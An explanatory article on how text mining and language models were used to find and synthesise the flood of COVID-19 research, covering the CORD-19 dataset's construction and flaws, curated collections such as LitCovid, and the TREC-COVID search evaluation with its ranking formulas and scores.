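# What the mining of the COVID-19 literature shows about using AI to synthesise research under time pressure

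## The flood of COVID-19 papers and the work of synthesising them

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, was first reported in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. The first papers on it appeared within weeks, and by the spring of 2020 new ones were coming out faster than any person or team could read them. Doctors, health ministries and other researchers still had to act on the findings, so someone had to locate the papers, judge them and put them together. This work, called evidence synthesis, is slow when people do it well by hand. In 2020 and 2021 dozens of teams built software to speed it up, much of it with machine learning (programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote).

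### How fast the literature grew

Scientific publishing normally grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 17 years, according to *COVID-19 and the scientific publishing system* (Nane, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues, 2022). *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 19,000 COVID-19 papers at the end of April 2020 and more than 125,000 at the end of October, more than a sixfold rise in six months. Reading the literature of June 2020 at 15 minutes a paper would take 287 days without a break, according to an Axios article that month, *AI helps scientists decipher flood of coronavirus research*. At the same pace, the October total would take about three and a half years.

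Published counts of COVID-19 papers vary widely. Nane and colleagues found 464,217 records up to 31 May 2021. More than eight months later, on 16 February 2022, Zia, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found less than half as many, 228,640, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Data Mining*. Both figures are sound, but they come from different databases. Nane and colleagues used Dimensions, a very broad database that includes preprints, book chapters and conference papers as well as journal articles. They searched the full text, so a paper on school closures that mentions COVID-19 once would count. Zia and colleagues counted articles in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's much narrower index of biomedical literature.

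A count of COVID-19 papers means little without its database, date and search terms. Some searches pick up older research. Porter, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature*, ran the Library's own broad coronavirus query on PubMed in July 2020 and got 47,607 records, but only 29,156 were dated 2020. The query also matches papers on earlier coronavirus diseases such as SARS and MERS, and the records go back to 1949. Some counts include the same work twice, as a preprint and as a journal article. Published figures for 2020 alone range from about 41,000 PubMed articles with abstracts (*The long COVID research literature*) to "over 400 000" coronavirus-related publications (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022, *Data science approaches to confronting the COVID-19 pandemic*).

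Most of this material was also not what someone choosing a treatment needed. *Transparency of COVID-19-related research* examined 186,157 full-text articles that had appeared by June 2022, of which about 12% were letters and 11% were review articles. Only 1,202, or less than 1%, were randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance and so give the best evidence on whether a treatment works. Finding the few papers relevant to a question about a drug was therefore at least as hard as reading them.

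### The steps of a systematic review

Long before 2020, medicine had a well-developed method for synthesising evidence, the systematic review, which follows a protocol, a written plan fixed in advance. The best-known producer of these reviews is Cochrane, an international non-profit network of researchers, clinicians and patients, whose handbook sets out how to conduct one.

A review begins with a protocol, which states the question, usually as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (hospital patients with COVID-19, a steroid, usual care, death within 28 days). It also sets out which studies will be included and how the team will handle them. The team writes the protocol before looking at the studies because, as Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review*, reviewers who already know some of the results may unintentionally frame the question or the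 inclusion criteria around the answer they expect.

Next, the team searches several databases, without limits on language or publication status. It may also look for unpublished results, because whether a study gets published can depend on what it found. Reviewers then screen the records, normally reading titles and abstracts first and full papers afterwards, to decide which studies meet the criteria. From those studies they extract data such as the number of patients, the dose and the number of deaths in each group. At least two people select the studies and extract the data independently, to catch errors, and Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone.

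During appraisal, the team judges how far to trust each study. For a trial, this means checking how patients were assigned to groups, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and how the investigators collected, analysed and reported the data. The team rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear, using criteria already set in the protocol.

Last comes pooling. Where the studies measured the same thing, the team can combine them in a meta-analysis. In the simplest version each study $i$ contributes an estimated effect $y_i$, and the pooled effect is

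$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / v_i}{\sum_i 1 / v_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much chance alone could have moved it. Large, precise studies therefore count for more. Nothing in the formula registers whether a trial was honest or competent. An invented trial weighs exactly as much as a real one with the same variance, so a team that skips appraisal gets a very precise-looking number and no protection at all.

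Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) say in *Introduction*, the handbook's opening chapter, that a full review often takes more than two years after its protocol is published. On that schedule, a team that published its protocol in March 2020 would have reported in the spring of 2022 or later. Reviews also go out of date. In *Updating a review*, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) cite a study of 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 in which the median review needed an update after 5.5 years, though 7% were already out of date when published. Those reviews covered ordinary medical topics, whereas the PubMed collection that Porter and colleagues tracked grew by almost half in the two months after July 2020.

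Reviewers could adapt the systematic review to that pace in two ways. A rapid review keeps the outline of a systematic review but gives up some of its safeguards. For example, a team might search fewer databases, or have one person screen studies where a full review would use two. Cumpston and colleagues describe difficult choices between rigour and speed, and report that Cochrane published notably more rapid reviews during the pandemic. A living review keeps the safeguards, but the team repeats the search at short intervals, such as every month, and adds new studies to the published review as they appear. This makes sense when the question matters, new studies arrive often and any of them might change the answer, which was largely true of COVID-19 treatment in 2020. Unlike a rapid review, which saves labour, a living review commits the team to work with no obvious end.

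### What the software was for

Text mining is the use of software to find documents in a large collection or extract particular information from them. *Text mining approaches for dealing with the rapidly expanding literature on COVID-19* (Wang and Lo, 2020) listed 39 such systems for the COVID-19 literature within the pandemic's first year. Most worked on CORD-19, a free, machine-readable collection of coronavirus papers. Many used language models, which are neural networks trained on text. The language models of 2020 mostly scored or labelled passages that people had written, and could not write a review in response to a question.

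Wang and Lo sorted the systems by task (search, question answering, summarisation and so on) and not by the steps of a review. Setting their list against those steps gives this:

| Step of a review | Kind of tool in 2020 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | None | None |
| Search | Search engines for the COVID-19 literature | Covidex ranks papers against a query that the user types |
| Screening | No dedicated tool; some search filters help | DOC Search accepts queries by population, intervention and outcome |
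| Extraction | Programs that mark up or pull out facts; question answering | COVID-SEE picks out populations, interventions and outcomes; covidAsk highlights the passage that answers a question |
| Appraisal | None; claim checking comes nearest | SciFact labels papers as supporting or refuting a claim |
| Pooling | Summaries in prose, with no statistics | CAiRE-Covid writes a summary across several papers |

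Thirty of the 39 systems offered search, seven answered questions, two wrote summaries and one checked claims. None appraised studies. SciFact could label a paper as supporting the claim that a drug works, but it did not assess whether the paper was reliable, and a badly run trial can support a claim as firmly as a good one.

Wang and Lo gathered their list from a form on the CORD-19 website, papers and social media, so they may have missed software that review teams used among themselves. Because sorting records by eligibility is a standard text-classification task, the gap at screening may partly reflect where they looked. They did urge builders to make systems that help produce systematic reviews, and they observed that very few of the working systems had a clinical focus.

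### Precision and recall

Two numbers recur whenever anyone tests a tool for search or screening. Recall is the share of all eligible items that the system finds. Precision is the share of the items it returns that are eligible. Suppose 100 eligible papers exist on some question, and a search returns 200 papers, of which 80 are eligible. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is 80 out of 200, or 40%. (Reviewers often say "sensitivity" where computer scientists say "recall". It is the same quantity.)

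Literature searches involve a trade-off between sensitivity and precision. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* explains that a search with many broad terms finds most of the eligible papers but also many irrelevant ones, while a search with a few exact terms returns few irrelevant papers but misses eligible studies with vague abstracts.

Reviewers will tolerate ineligible papers in their search results. In the example the search returned 120 of them, and the University of Newcastle's *Develop a search strategy* quotes an estimate from the Cochrane handbook that one person can screen 60 to 120 abstracts an hour. Screening them would therefore take an hour or two of one person's time, or perhaps twice that in total with two screeners. But reviewers never see the 20 papers that the search missed, so they can't appraise them or extract their data, and no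 later step can recover them. The missing papers may also differ systematically from the 80 that the search found. If trials that found no benefit are harder to find, the pooled effect will be too large. This is why Cochrane's conduct standards require searches to maximise sensitivity and ask only for "reasonable" precision.

A doctor with a patient waiting has different needs. She will read perhaps the first five results, so it doesn't matter to her whether the system also found the eightieth. At 40% precision, three of those five papers would be irrelevant, and she has no time to sort through them. A search engine can therefore work well for her but poorly for a systematic review, and a good score on either precision or recall is no evidence about the other.

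Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. A team can measure precision by checking the papers a search returns, but to measure recall it must also know how many eligible papers exist. The example assumed there were 100, but in practice the team does not know the total. It can instead take a set of papers it already knows to be eligible and see what share of them the search finds. This is a useful check, but it depends on how the team found that set.

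### Preprints

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, in which a journal asks other scientists to scrutinise a manuscript and decides on their advice whether to publish it. Authors upload the manuscript to a server, such as medRxiv for the medical sciences. The server's staff run basic checks and post it within days. Publication in a journal takes about six months in the life sciences, according to Fraser and colleagues. Journals also reject almost half of all submissions, which then have to start again elsewhere.

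An epidemic can be over in six months. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* cites a finding that the SARS epidemic ended before 93% of the studies about it had come out. According to *No revolution* (2021), a news article in *Science*, the average time from submission to acceptance for papers on COVID-19 and related topics fell from about 130 days in January 2020 but was still about 90 days in July. The same article gives the strongest argument for releasing results before peer review. In June 2020 a preprint reported that dexamethasone, a corticosteroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. Doctors changed their practice quickly, and similar data did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal for another three weeks.

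Preprints made up about 35% of the COVID-19 papers that Fraser and colleagues counted up to the end of April 2020, and about 25% by the end of October, as the journals caught up. Levchenko, Parkin and colleagues (2024) found in *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* that only about 2–7% of COVID-19 journal articles from 2020 to 2023 had first appeared as preprints, so a reviewer who wanted high recall had to search both preprints and journals.

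Preprints appear quickly because they have not yet been peer reviewed. Peer review is fallible, and journals also had to retract prominent COVID-19 papers, but readers of preprints lack even that check. The emergency therefore left more of the work of judging whether studies were sound to the people doing the synthesis, and none of Wang and Lo's 39 systems helped with that step. Searching faster does not help much if it only delivers unsound studies sooner. Which parts of evidence synthesis can machines speed up without people losing the ability to tell true findings from false ones?

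## Collecting the papers into one usable dataset

In early 2020 the COVID-19 literature was spread across journals, PubMed and preprint servers, in different formats and under different licences. Before anyone could build a search engine for it, someone had to gather the papers and turn them into text that a program could read. Wang and Lo point out that building a text-mining system, starting with the corpus, can take months or years. CORD-19, the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset, was meant to collect and convert the papers once so that each team did not have to do it separately.

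The White House contacted the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, on 6 March 2020. According to the institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, in *The Story of the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19)*, its team started building the dataset on 11 March, had a first version two days later and released it on 16 March, ten days after the White House made contact.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coordinated the partners. Microsoft's tools located the papers, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (a philanthropic organisation) gave access to preprints, the National Library of Medicine supplied published literature, and the Allen Institute converted the papers into machine-readable form. CSET's *Call to Action to the Tech Community on New Machine Readable COVID-19* reports that the first release contained over 29,000 articles, more than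 13,000 of them with full text. The White House asked AI researchers to use the articles to answer a list of urgent scientific questions and to post their tools on Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

### Choosing the papers and converting them to text

By June 2020 the institute was drawing on PubMed, PubMed Central (the Library's free archive of full articles), the World Health Organization's COVID-19 database and three preprint servers. *CORD-19* (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the institute included any paper whose title, abstract or body contained at least one of nine terms, such as "COVID-19", "Coronavirus", "SARS-CoV" or "Middle East Respiratory Syndrome", without then checking whether the paper was about the new disease.

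This brought in many papers that were not about COVID-19. *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for COVID-19 Related Papers* (Pivetta, 2024) reports that the release of 1 October 2020 had 268,170 English abstracts, of which only 72,920 (27%) contained "COVID-19" or "COVID". The true share of COVID-19 papers was somewhat higher, since some authors wrote only "SARS-CoV-2" or "novel coronavirus". The older papers were included deliberately, because research on SARS and MERS might bear on the new virus.

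According to Lo and colleagues, CORD-19 also had gaps in its coverage of government and technical reports, the social sciences, and papers in languages other than English, especially the Chinese papers from the first weeks of the epidemic. A review team that searched only this corpus would have missed some of the earliest clinical reports.

The institute next converted the PDFs into a standard structured format. A PDF records how a page should look, so software has to infer which words form a heading, a paragraph or a footnote. The institute used a program called GROBID to identify these parts, then converted its output. This succeeded for more than 90% of the PDFs. Articles from PubMed Central also came as XML, in which the publisher has already labelled the parts, and the XML usually gave cleaner text.

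The dataset captured tables much less well. Tables hold the sample sizes and results that a reviewer needs to extract, so the institute used separate IBM software to recover them. It then attached each table to its paper if the caption closely matched one that the main pipeline had found. The software extracted 188,000 tables, but the institute could match only 33,000, about 18%. Lo and colleagues attribute most of the failures to differences in how the two programs read the captions. For most papers, then, a program working from CORD-19 could read the description of the results in the text but not the table of results.

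### One study, two documents

The same paper often arrived from several sources, so the institute had to decide which records to merge. It compared their identifiers, such as the DOI (a permanent code for a published document) and the number that PubMed assigns. It merged two records if they shared at least one identifier and none conflicted. *Searching for scientific evidence in a pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) adds that records with the same title could also be merged if no identifiers conflicted.

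Suppose two records share DOI $x$ and PubMed number $z$, and a third arrives with DOI $x$ but PubMed number $z'$. The third record stays separate because its PubMed number differs. The rule errs towards keeping duplicates, and Lo and colleagues argue that a few extra copies do less harm than deleting a paper that might be unique and useful. This is the right way for a search tool to err, for the same reason that reviewers put recall before precision.

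A large side effect, though, is that CORD-19 kept a preprint and the journal article that grew out of it as two documents, because they normally have different DOIs and therefore conflict. Roberts and colleagues consider this choice justified because a paper can change significantly between versions.

CORD-19 can hold two documents about one trial when a preprint is later published in a journal. For example, investigators might post a paper on medRxiv in June 2020 about a steroid trial in 400 hospital patients. The preprint gets a DOI. Its abstract mentions COVID-19, so the keyword query picks it up, the pipeline converts the PDF, and the paper enters CORD-19 with its own identifier. In September, a journal publishes the revised paper under the same title and a new DOI. The publisher's record and PubMed's record share the new DOI, so they merge with each other but not with the preprint. CORD-19's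 metadata file has no column that links versions of a paper.

A program that treats every document as a study will now count 800 patients. The damage carries through to the pooling formula. Say the steroid trial found that deaths fell by 6 percentage points, and one other trial, with the same variance $v$, found no change. The correct pooled effect is

$$\frac{6 + 0}{2} = 3 \text{ points, with variance } \frac{v}{2}.$$

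If the steroid trial goes in twice, the result is

$$\frac{6 + 6 + 0}{3} = 4 \text{ points, with variance } \frac{v}{3}.$$

The estimated benefit has grown by a third and looks more precise, although no patients were added. A careful reviewer with both papers open would probably notice that they share hospitals and authors, but software that tallies documents for and against a treatment would count them separately.

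Removing duplicates by DOI catches repeated copies of one document, but a preprint and its journal article have different DOIs, so both remain in the dataset. Sketch Engine's *What is the COVID-19 corpus?* reports many duplicates in the CORD-19 data and describes removing them by DOI for a version of the corpus meant for studying language.

The dataset also had smaller problems. In its documentation, the Allen Institute for AI (2020) describes a paper that took up two rows of the metadata file because Elsevier and PubMed Central had sent different details for it. The institute kept both rows because combining them would have meant changing the file's layout and breaking other people's programs. It also found two Elsevier DOIs that led to the same PDF because of a publisher error. Some publishers entered unknown publication dates as 31 December, so a paper from April could have a date months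 in the future, which is awkward for a living review that searches by date.

The institute acknowledged these limits in its documentation, which describes the cleaning as good enough for most text mining but not for people who wanted to read the papers directly. Users of the finished tools may not have known this.

### Papers that vanished between releases

The institute updated CORD-19 daily from 26 May 2020 and later moved to weekly releases. Each release added new papers but could also lack some from the one before. NIST, the US standards institute, which helped run a series of search-engine tests on CORD-19, warned that articles could drop out because the original source no longer offered them or because they no longer met the rules for inclusion. Other articles only seemed to drop out because their CORD-19 identifier had changed, which could happen, for example, when a journal published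 a preprint.

The biggest upheaval that Roberts and colleagues describe came in May 2020. Between the releases of 1 May and 19 May the corpus more than doubled, from 59,851 articles to 128,492, at about the time that PubMed joined the sources. Over the same 18 days about 7,000 articles dropped out, which is some 12% of the earlier release. About 2,000 of the 7,000 had only changed identifier. The other 5,000 or so were really gone, and some of the articles that stayed had new text. (About 600 of the 7,000 already had relevance judgments, which made the search engines harder to score.)

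If reviewers say only that they "searched CORD-19 in May 2020", readers can't tell which release they used. Each release had a date stamp and a file listing the changes, so reviewers could name the exact version. Many users seem to have struggled with this and with more basic problems. For *An Infrastructure for Curating, Querying, and Augmenting Document Data*, Subrahmanian, Sousa Amaral and colleagues (2023) read through the Kaggle forum and found people asking about duplicate entries, parsing errors and corrupted files. One participant had counted 5,143 corrupted files out of 128,025.

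Subrahmanian and colleagues also saw participants repeating the same chores, such as loading the data and converting it between formats. About 1,600 Kaggle notebooks survive, but most are records of individual investigations, with no clear way to build on them. CORD-19 saved participants from having to gather papers from half a dozen sources, which was probably the hardest part, but they still duplicated a lot of each other's work.

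### Collections with people in the loop

LitCovid, which the National Library of Medicine launched in February 2020, covers only articles in PubMed and leaves out preprints. Every day a classifier identifies which new PubMed articles are about COVID-19, and curators review the results. By September 2022 LitCovid held nearly 300,000 articles and was growing by about 10,000 a month (Chen, Allot and colleagues, 2022, *LitCovid in 2022*).

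Distinguishing papers about COVID-19 from those that only mentioned it became more important as the pandemic went on. Chen and colleagues cite a tuberculosis paper that mentions COVID-19 only to say that it kills more people. Other papers named the disease only in the funding statement. CORD-19's query would accept any of these. The LitCovid curators picked out hundreds of such papers by hand and used them to retrain the classifier, which then reached a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 95.4% on about 10,000 test articles. At 10,000 articles a month, that recall would still mean losing nearly 500 eligible ones, unless the curators caught them.

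Keyword searches can also miss relevant papers, as they did with long COVID, the lasting illness that some patients develop. Nearly 70% of LitCovid's articles on long COVID do not use that name in the title or abstract, partly because researchers were writing about the condition before they had agreed what to call it. By July 2022, LitCovid had 9,084 articles on the topic, while a keyword search of PubMed found 2,261. The classifier for this topic was weaker, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 88%, so the curators had more to correct.

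The Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register is for people writing systematic reviews. It includes only primary studies in humans, which rules out editorials, animal experiments and existing reviews. Each entry covers one study, so a trial's registration, preprint, journal article and any retraction notice are grouped together. The imaginary steroid trial would appear once, with both versions attached. This keeps the information that CORD-19 was meant to preserve and avoids the double counting. Grouping the reports takes work, because someone has to recognise that two of them describe the same patients.

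COVID-19 L·OVE (short for "Living OVerview of Evidence") comes from the Epistemonikos Foundation, a non-profit in Chile. It arranges the evidence by clinical question and includes systematic reviews as well as primary studies, so a doctor can look up a treatment and see whether anyone has already synthesised the evidence on it.

| Collection | Main purpose | Scope | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
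| CORD-19 | Raw material for text mining | Papers and preprints that match coronavirus keywords | Engineers maintain the pipeline; no paper-by-paper review |
| LitCovid | Keeping up with published research | PubMed articles about COVID-19, no preprints | Curators review the classifier's output |
| Cochrane register | Finding studies for reviews | Primary studies in humans, including preprints | People screen records and link reports of one study, with help from a classifier |
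| L·OVE | Finding evidence on a clinical question | Systematic reviews and primary studies | People check what the software has sorted |

CORD-19 was the natural choice for developers of text-mining systems because it was large and included full text, but the Cochrane register was the better starting point for a review team.

### Missing text and temporary licences

CORD-19 included the full text of fewer than half its articles. The share was about 45% in March 2020. By mid-September, according to Wang and Lo, the corpus had more than 260,000 entries and 105,000 full texts, or about 40%. For the rest, programs had at most an abstract to process.

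Copyright was a large part of the reason. Many publishers opened their coronavirus papers through PubMed Central for the emergency, but Wang and Lo name the JAMA journals as an exception. Some licences let people read a paper but not redistribute it, so it couldn't be included in a shared dataset. Papers on other infectious diseases, or on biology that might have been relevant, mostly stayed behind paywalls.

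The emergency licences were also temporary. Elsevier, for example, granted its permission for as long as its COVID-19 resource centre remained active. Lo and colleagues did not know how long such licences would last, and Wang and Lo warned that publishers might revoke them, which would nullify datasets and the systems that teams had built on them. The institute recorded a licence for each paper, with the code "els-covid" for Elsevier's special terms, so that the papers at risk could at least be identified. Where it had several copies of a paper, it preferred the one with the most permissive licence.

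The last release came out on 2 June 2022, with well over a million entries. AWS's *COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19)* still lists the files for public download. They are useful for testing software or repeating old experiments, but a search tool that relies on them alone will miss COVID-19 research published after mid-2022. A living review also goes out of date when its funding runs out, but its readers may not notice that the updates have stopped.

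The research tools of 2025 and 2026 that use language models mostly draw on much larger indexes covering all of science, such as Semantic Scholar, which the Allen Institute also runs, and OpenAlex. These indexes have become better at linking versions of the same paper. OpenAlex, for instance, can list a preprint and its journal article as two locations of a single work, but only if its software matches them. Paywalls still limit what the tools can read. A tool can generally read a whole paper if it is open access, if the publisher has licensed the text or if the user uploads a copy. Otherwise it has to work from the abstract, which seldom gives enough detail about how a trial assigned its patients or handled missing data to judge the trial's risk of bias.

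## Searching the literature: what TREC-COVID found

Most of the systems that Wang and Lo listed offered search, but in the spring of 2020 nobody knew which of them searched well. Their methods ranged from decades-old word-counting formulas to the newest language models. TREC-COVID tested these methods by giving every team the same papers and questions. NIST organised it with the Allen Institute, the National Library of Medicine and two American universities.

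### Ranking by keywords

The standard keyword method is BM25 (short for "Best Match 25"). It scores a document $d$ on each word $t$ of the query $q$ and adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}, \qquad \text{idf}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length, $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The builder chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$.

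The idf term (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. One TREC-COVID query was "coronavirus remdesivir" (remdesivir is an antiviral drug). If 40,000 articles in a corpus of 51,103 contained "coronavirus" and 300 contained "remdesivir", the idf values would be 0.24 and 5.14, so a mention of the drug would count about 21 times as much as a mention of the virus.

The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With the common settings $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, in a document of average length, the fraction is 1 for one mention, 1.31 for two and 1.74 for ten, and it always stays below 1.9. Long documents contain more words of every kind, so the formula gives each mention in them less weight. In a document of twice the average length, the fraction for a single mention is 0.84.

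BM25 needs no training, because everything in its formula except the two settings comes from counting words in the corpus. But it matches only words. Hall (2020), in *An NLU-Powered Tool to Explore COVID-19 Scientific Literature*, gives the example of "What regulates ACE2 expression?" (ACE2 is the protein through which the virus enters cells). A plain keyword search cannot distinguish papers on what regulates ACE2 from papers on what ACE2 regulates. It also does not match "COVID-19" in a query to "2019-nCoV" in a paper unless someone has added the synonym to the query, which is called query expansion.

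### Re-ranking with a language model

A language model can take word order and related meanings into account. Many TREC-COVID teams used BERT, which Google had released in 2018, or a related model. BERT first learns to predict hidden words in a large body of ordinary text. Its trainers then adjust it to a particular task with labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. For search, each example is a query, a document and a label marking the document as relevant or not.

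*Information Retrieval in an Infodemic* (Teodoro, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical design. Keyword formulas such as BM25 first picked 5,000 documents for a query. The program then joined the query to each document's text, cut the result to 512 words or word pieces, and ran it through the fine-tuned language model, which returned a relevance score. Finally, the program sorted the 5,000 documents by score. This method, called re-ranking, cannot recover a paper that the keyword formulas missed.

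Teams kept the keyword stage because running a model like BERT on every document for every query would have taken too long. An embedding model needs less computation. It turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A team can compute the vectors for a whole corpus in advance, and then each new query needs only one pass through the model and a search for the nearest vectors. Esteva, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 information retrieval with deep-learning based semantic search*, report that BERT would need about 50 million passes, or 65 hours on one graphics processor, to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, while an embedding model needs 10,000 passes and about five seconds.

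Their search engine, CO-Search, combined embeddings with two keyword methods and then re-ranked the first 1,000 documents. Like Teodoro and colleagues, they merged ranked lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is its rank in list $i$ and $k$ is a constant, which Teodoro and colleagues set to 60. A document that comes fifth in all three of three lists scores $3/65 = 0.046$. A document that comes first in one list and 500th in the other two scores only 0.020. Fusion therefore favours documents that several methods rank fairly high.

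Relevance feedback uses documents that someone has already judged relevant to find more documents on the same question. A "more like this" button is the simplest version. A system might add words from the relevant documents to the query, or fine-tune its re-ranker on the judgments. Either way, a person must judge some documents first, and nobody had done that in April 2020.

### Scoring a ranked list

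Precision and recall ignore the order of the results, but a user who reads from the top cares about it a great deal. TREC-COVID therefore relied heavily on NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. Assessors with biomedical training graded documents 2 (relevant), 1 (partially relevant) or 0 (not relevant). NDCG divides each grade by a discount that grows with the rank $r$, adds up the first $k$ results and compares the sum with the best possible ordering:

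$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}, \qquad \text{DCG@}k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{\text{grade}_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Suppose a corpus holds just three documents, and a system returns them with the grades 2, 0 and 1, in that order. The discounts are 1, 1.58 and 2, so

$$\text{DCG} = \frac{2}{1} + \frac{0}{1.58} + \frac{1}{2} = 2.5.$$

The ideal order is 2, 1, 0, which gives $2 + 1/1.58 = 2.63$. NDCG is $2.5 / 2.63 = 0.95$. The system loses 5% for putting a useless paper above a partly useful one. (Some researchers replace the grade with $2^{\text{grade}} - 1$, which gives a fully relevant document three times the credit of a partial one. The same list then scores 0.96, so anyone comparing scores should check which version they use.)

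NDCG@10 scores only the first ten results, so it suits the doctor with a patient waiting much better than a review team. The assessors eventually found 765 fully relevant documents for the query "COVID inflammatory response". A system that put ten of them at the top and missed the other 755 would get a perfect score of 1.

### Five rounds between April and August

A typical TREC evaluation gives teams two to six months to submit results on a fixed set of documents. TREC-COVID instead ran five short rounds, which opened between April and July 2020. Each later round used a newer release of CORD-19 and added five questions to the original 30. Roberts and colleagues count 92 teams and 556 submissions, though some teams entered under more than one name. The organisers found topics in searches people had submitted to the National Library of Medicine and in Twitter discussions. They added a question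 about dexamethasone in the last round, just as the journal article on the main trial came out.

Each topic had a short query, a full question and a longer narrative describing what the searcher wanted. For each topic, a team submitted a "run", a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents. Automatic runs involved no human help. Feedback runs were also automatic, but the systems could learn from the judgments of earlier rounds. In manual runs a person helped, for example by rewording a query.

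| Round | Runs due | Articles | Topics | Runs | Best automatic or feedback run | NDCG | Automatic runs in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 April | 51,103 | 30 | 143 | sabir (automatic) | 0.608 | No feedback runs yet |
| 2 | 13 May | 59,851 | 35 | 136 | CMT (feedback) | 0.677 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 June | 128,492 | 40 | 79 | covidex (feedback) | 0.774 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 July | 157,817 | 45 | 72 | unique_ptr (feedback) | 0.784 | 9 |
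| 5 | 3 August | 191,175 | 50 | 126 | unique_ptr (feedback) | 0.850 | 0 |

### An old system wins, then falls behind

The best automatic run of Round 1 came from a team called sabir. Its software was based on SMART, a search system that goes back to at least 1985, and used no machine learning or biomedical knowledge. The team had instead studied which data fields CORD-19 contained and set up its search to suit them.

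Sabir led only narrowly, with a score of 0.608 against the runner-up's 0.603. The runner-up was also at a disadvantage, because the organisers had not used that run when they chose which documents to judge, and any unjudged document counted as irrelevant. The Round 1 result is still striking, because dozens of teams with modern methods failed to beat a system from the 1980s, but it does not show that the old system was much better.

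From Round 2 onwards, systems could learn from the judgments, and these feedback runs soon dominated the top of the ranking. Two automatic runs made the top ten in Round 2, but none did from Round 3 onwards, and the best automatic run in Round 5 came 33rd. Roberts and colleagues point out that teams were still trying automatic methods, with 49 automatic runs entered in Round 5, some of them by teams behind the best feedback runs. However, each team could enter up to eight runs in that round, so the 32 runs ahead of the best automatic one may have come from only a handful of teams.

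Feedback systems also had an advantage that many real users would lack. In Round 5, 45 of the 50 topics had appeared in earlier rounds, so these systems could train on hundreds of documents already judged for the same question. A team that updates a living review every month has similar judgments from its earlier updates. A doctor with a new question has none and can benefit only from what the system learned on other topics.

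Comparisons between the scores in the table mean much only within a round. The corpus and topics changed between rounds, so the rise from 0.608 to 0.850 does not show that search improved. The organisers scored the first ten results in Rounds 1 to 3 and the first 20 after that. They also removed documents they had already judged, so that no system could score by repeating known answers. In Round 5 a BM25 run from Teodoro and colleagues got 0.632, which is higher than sabir's winning score in Round 1, but BM25 had not overtaken sabir, because the test had changed. Within Round 5, that BM25 run scored far below the leader.

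### Better at the top of the list, not much further down

Teodoro and colleagues, who came fourth of the 28 teams in Round 5, published the scores of their system at each stage:

| Their run in Round 5 | NDCG@20 | Share of the known relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.632 | 60% |
| Three keyword formulas, fused | 0.648 | 61% |
| Three language models as re-rankers, fused | 0.772 | 64% |
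| Final combination | 0.796 | 64% |

The last column shows recall, measured against the 10,910 relevant documents that the assessors had identified. It hardly improved. The language models put many more relevant papers in the first 20 results, where a busy reader would see them. But a review team that read the whole list, up to 1,000 documents per topic, would have missed 36% of the known relevant papers with the best system and 40% with plain BM25. Most of the progress that TREC-COVID measured would therefore help the doctor rather than the review team.

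Teodoro and colleagues credit fusion for much of their gain. Alone, each of their three language models scored between 0.621 and 0.644, about the same as BM25, while the fused list scored 0.772. For the first topic, the three models' top three documents did not overlap, yet eight of the nine were relevant and the ninth had not been judged.

Unjudged documents may explain part of this jump. The team had submitted the fused list but not the three separate ones, so the separate lists probably contained more unjudged documents. On bpref, which counts only judged documents, the single models scored between 0.553 and 0.564, well above BM25's 0.502 and close to the fused list's 0.568. The individual language models were probably better, and the gain from fusion smaller, than the NDCG scores suggest.

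On some topics, almost every team's system did poorly. One such topic was guidance on triage, or deciding which infected patients to treat first. Teodoro and colleagues' best system returned papers about diagnosing the disease and missed one on "telephone triage of patients with respiratory complaints".

### Which features went with success

Chen and Hersh (2021), in *A comparative analysis of system features*, read the descriptions that teams filed with their runs, 110 from Round 2 and 111 from Round 5. They recorded each run's techniques and used regressions to see which were associated with higher scores.

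In Round 2, systems did better if their builders had fine-tuned them on the Round 1 judgments, on the text of CORD-19 or on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with labelled answers. Query expansion was also associated with higher scores. By Round 5, the advantage of fine-tuning had mostly disappeared. Chen and Hersh suggest this was because the runs had become more alike. Many teams had settled on BM25 followed by a neural re-ranker, and if nearly everyone uses a technique, a regression cannot show that it helps.

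Runs that included the narrative in the search tended to do worse in both rounds. Some narratives contained phrases beginning with "excluding" that described what the searcher did not want. A keyword system searches for the words in those phrases as it would any others.

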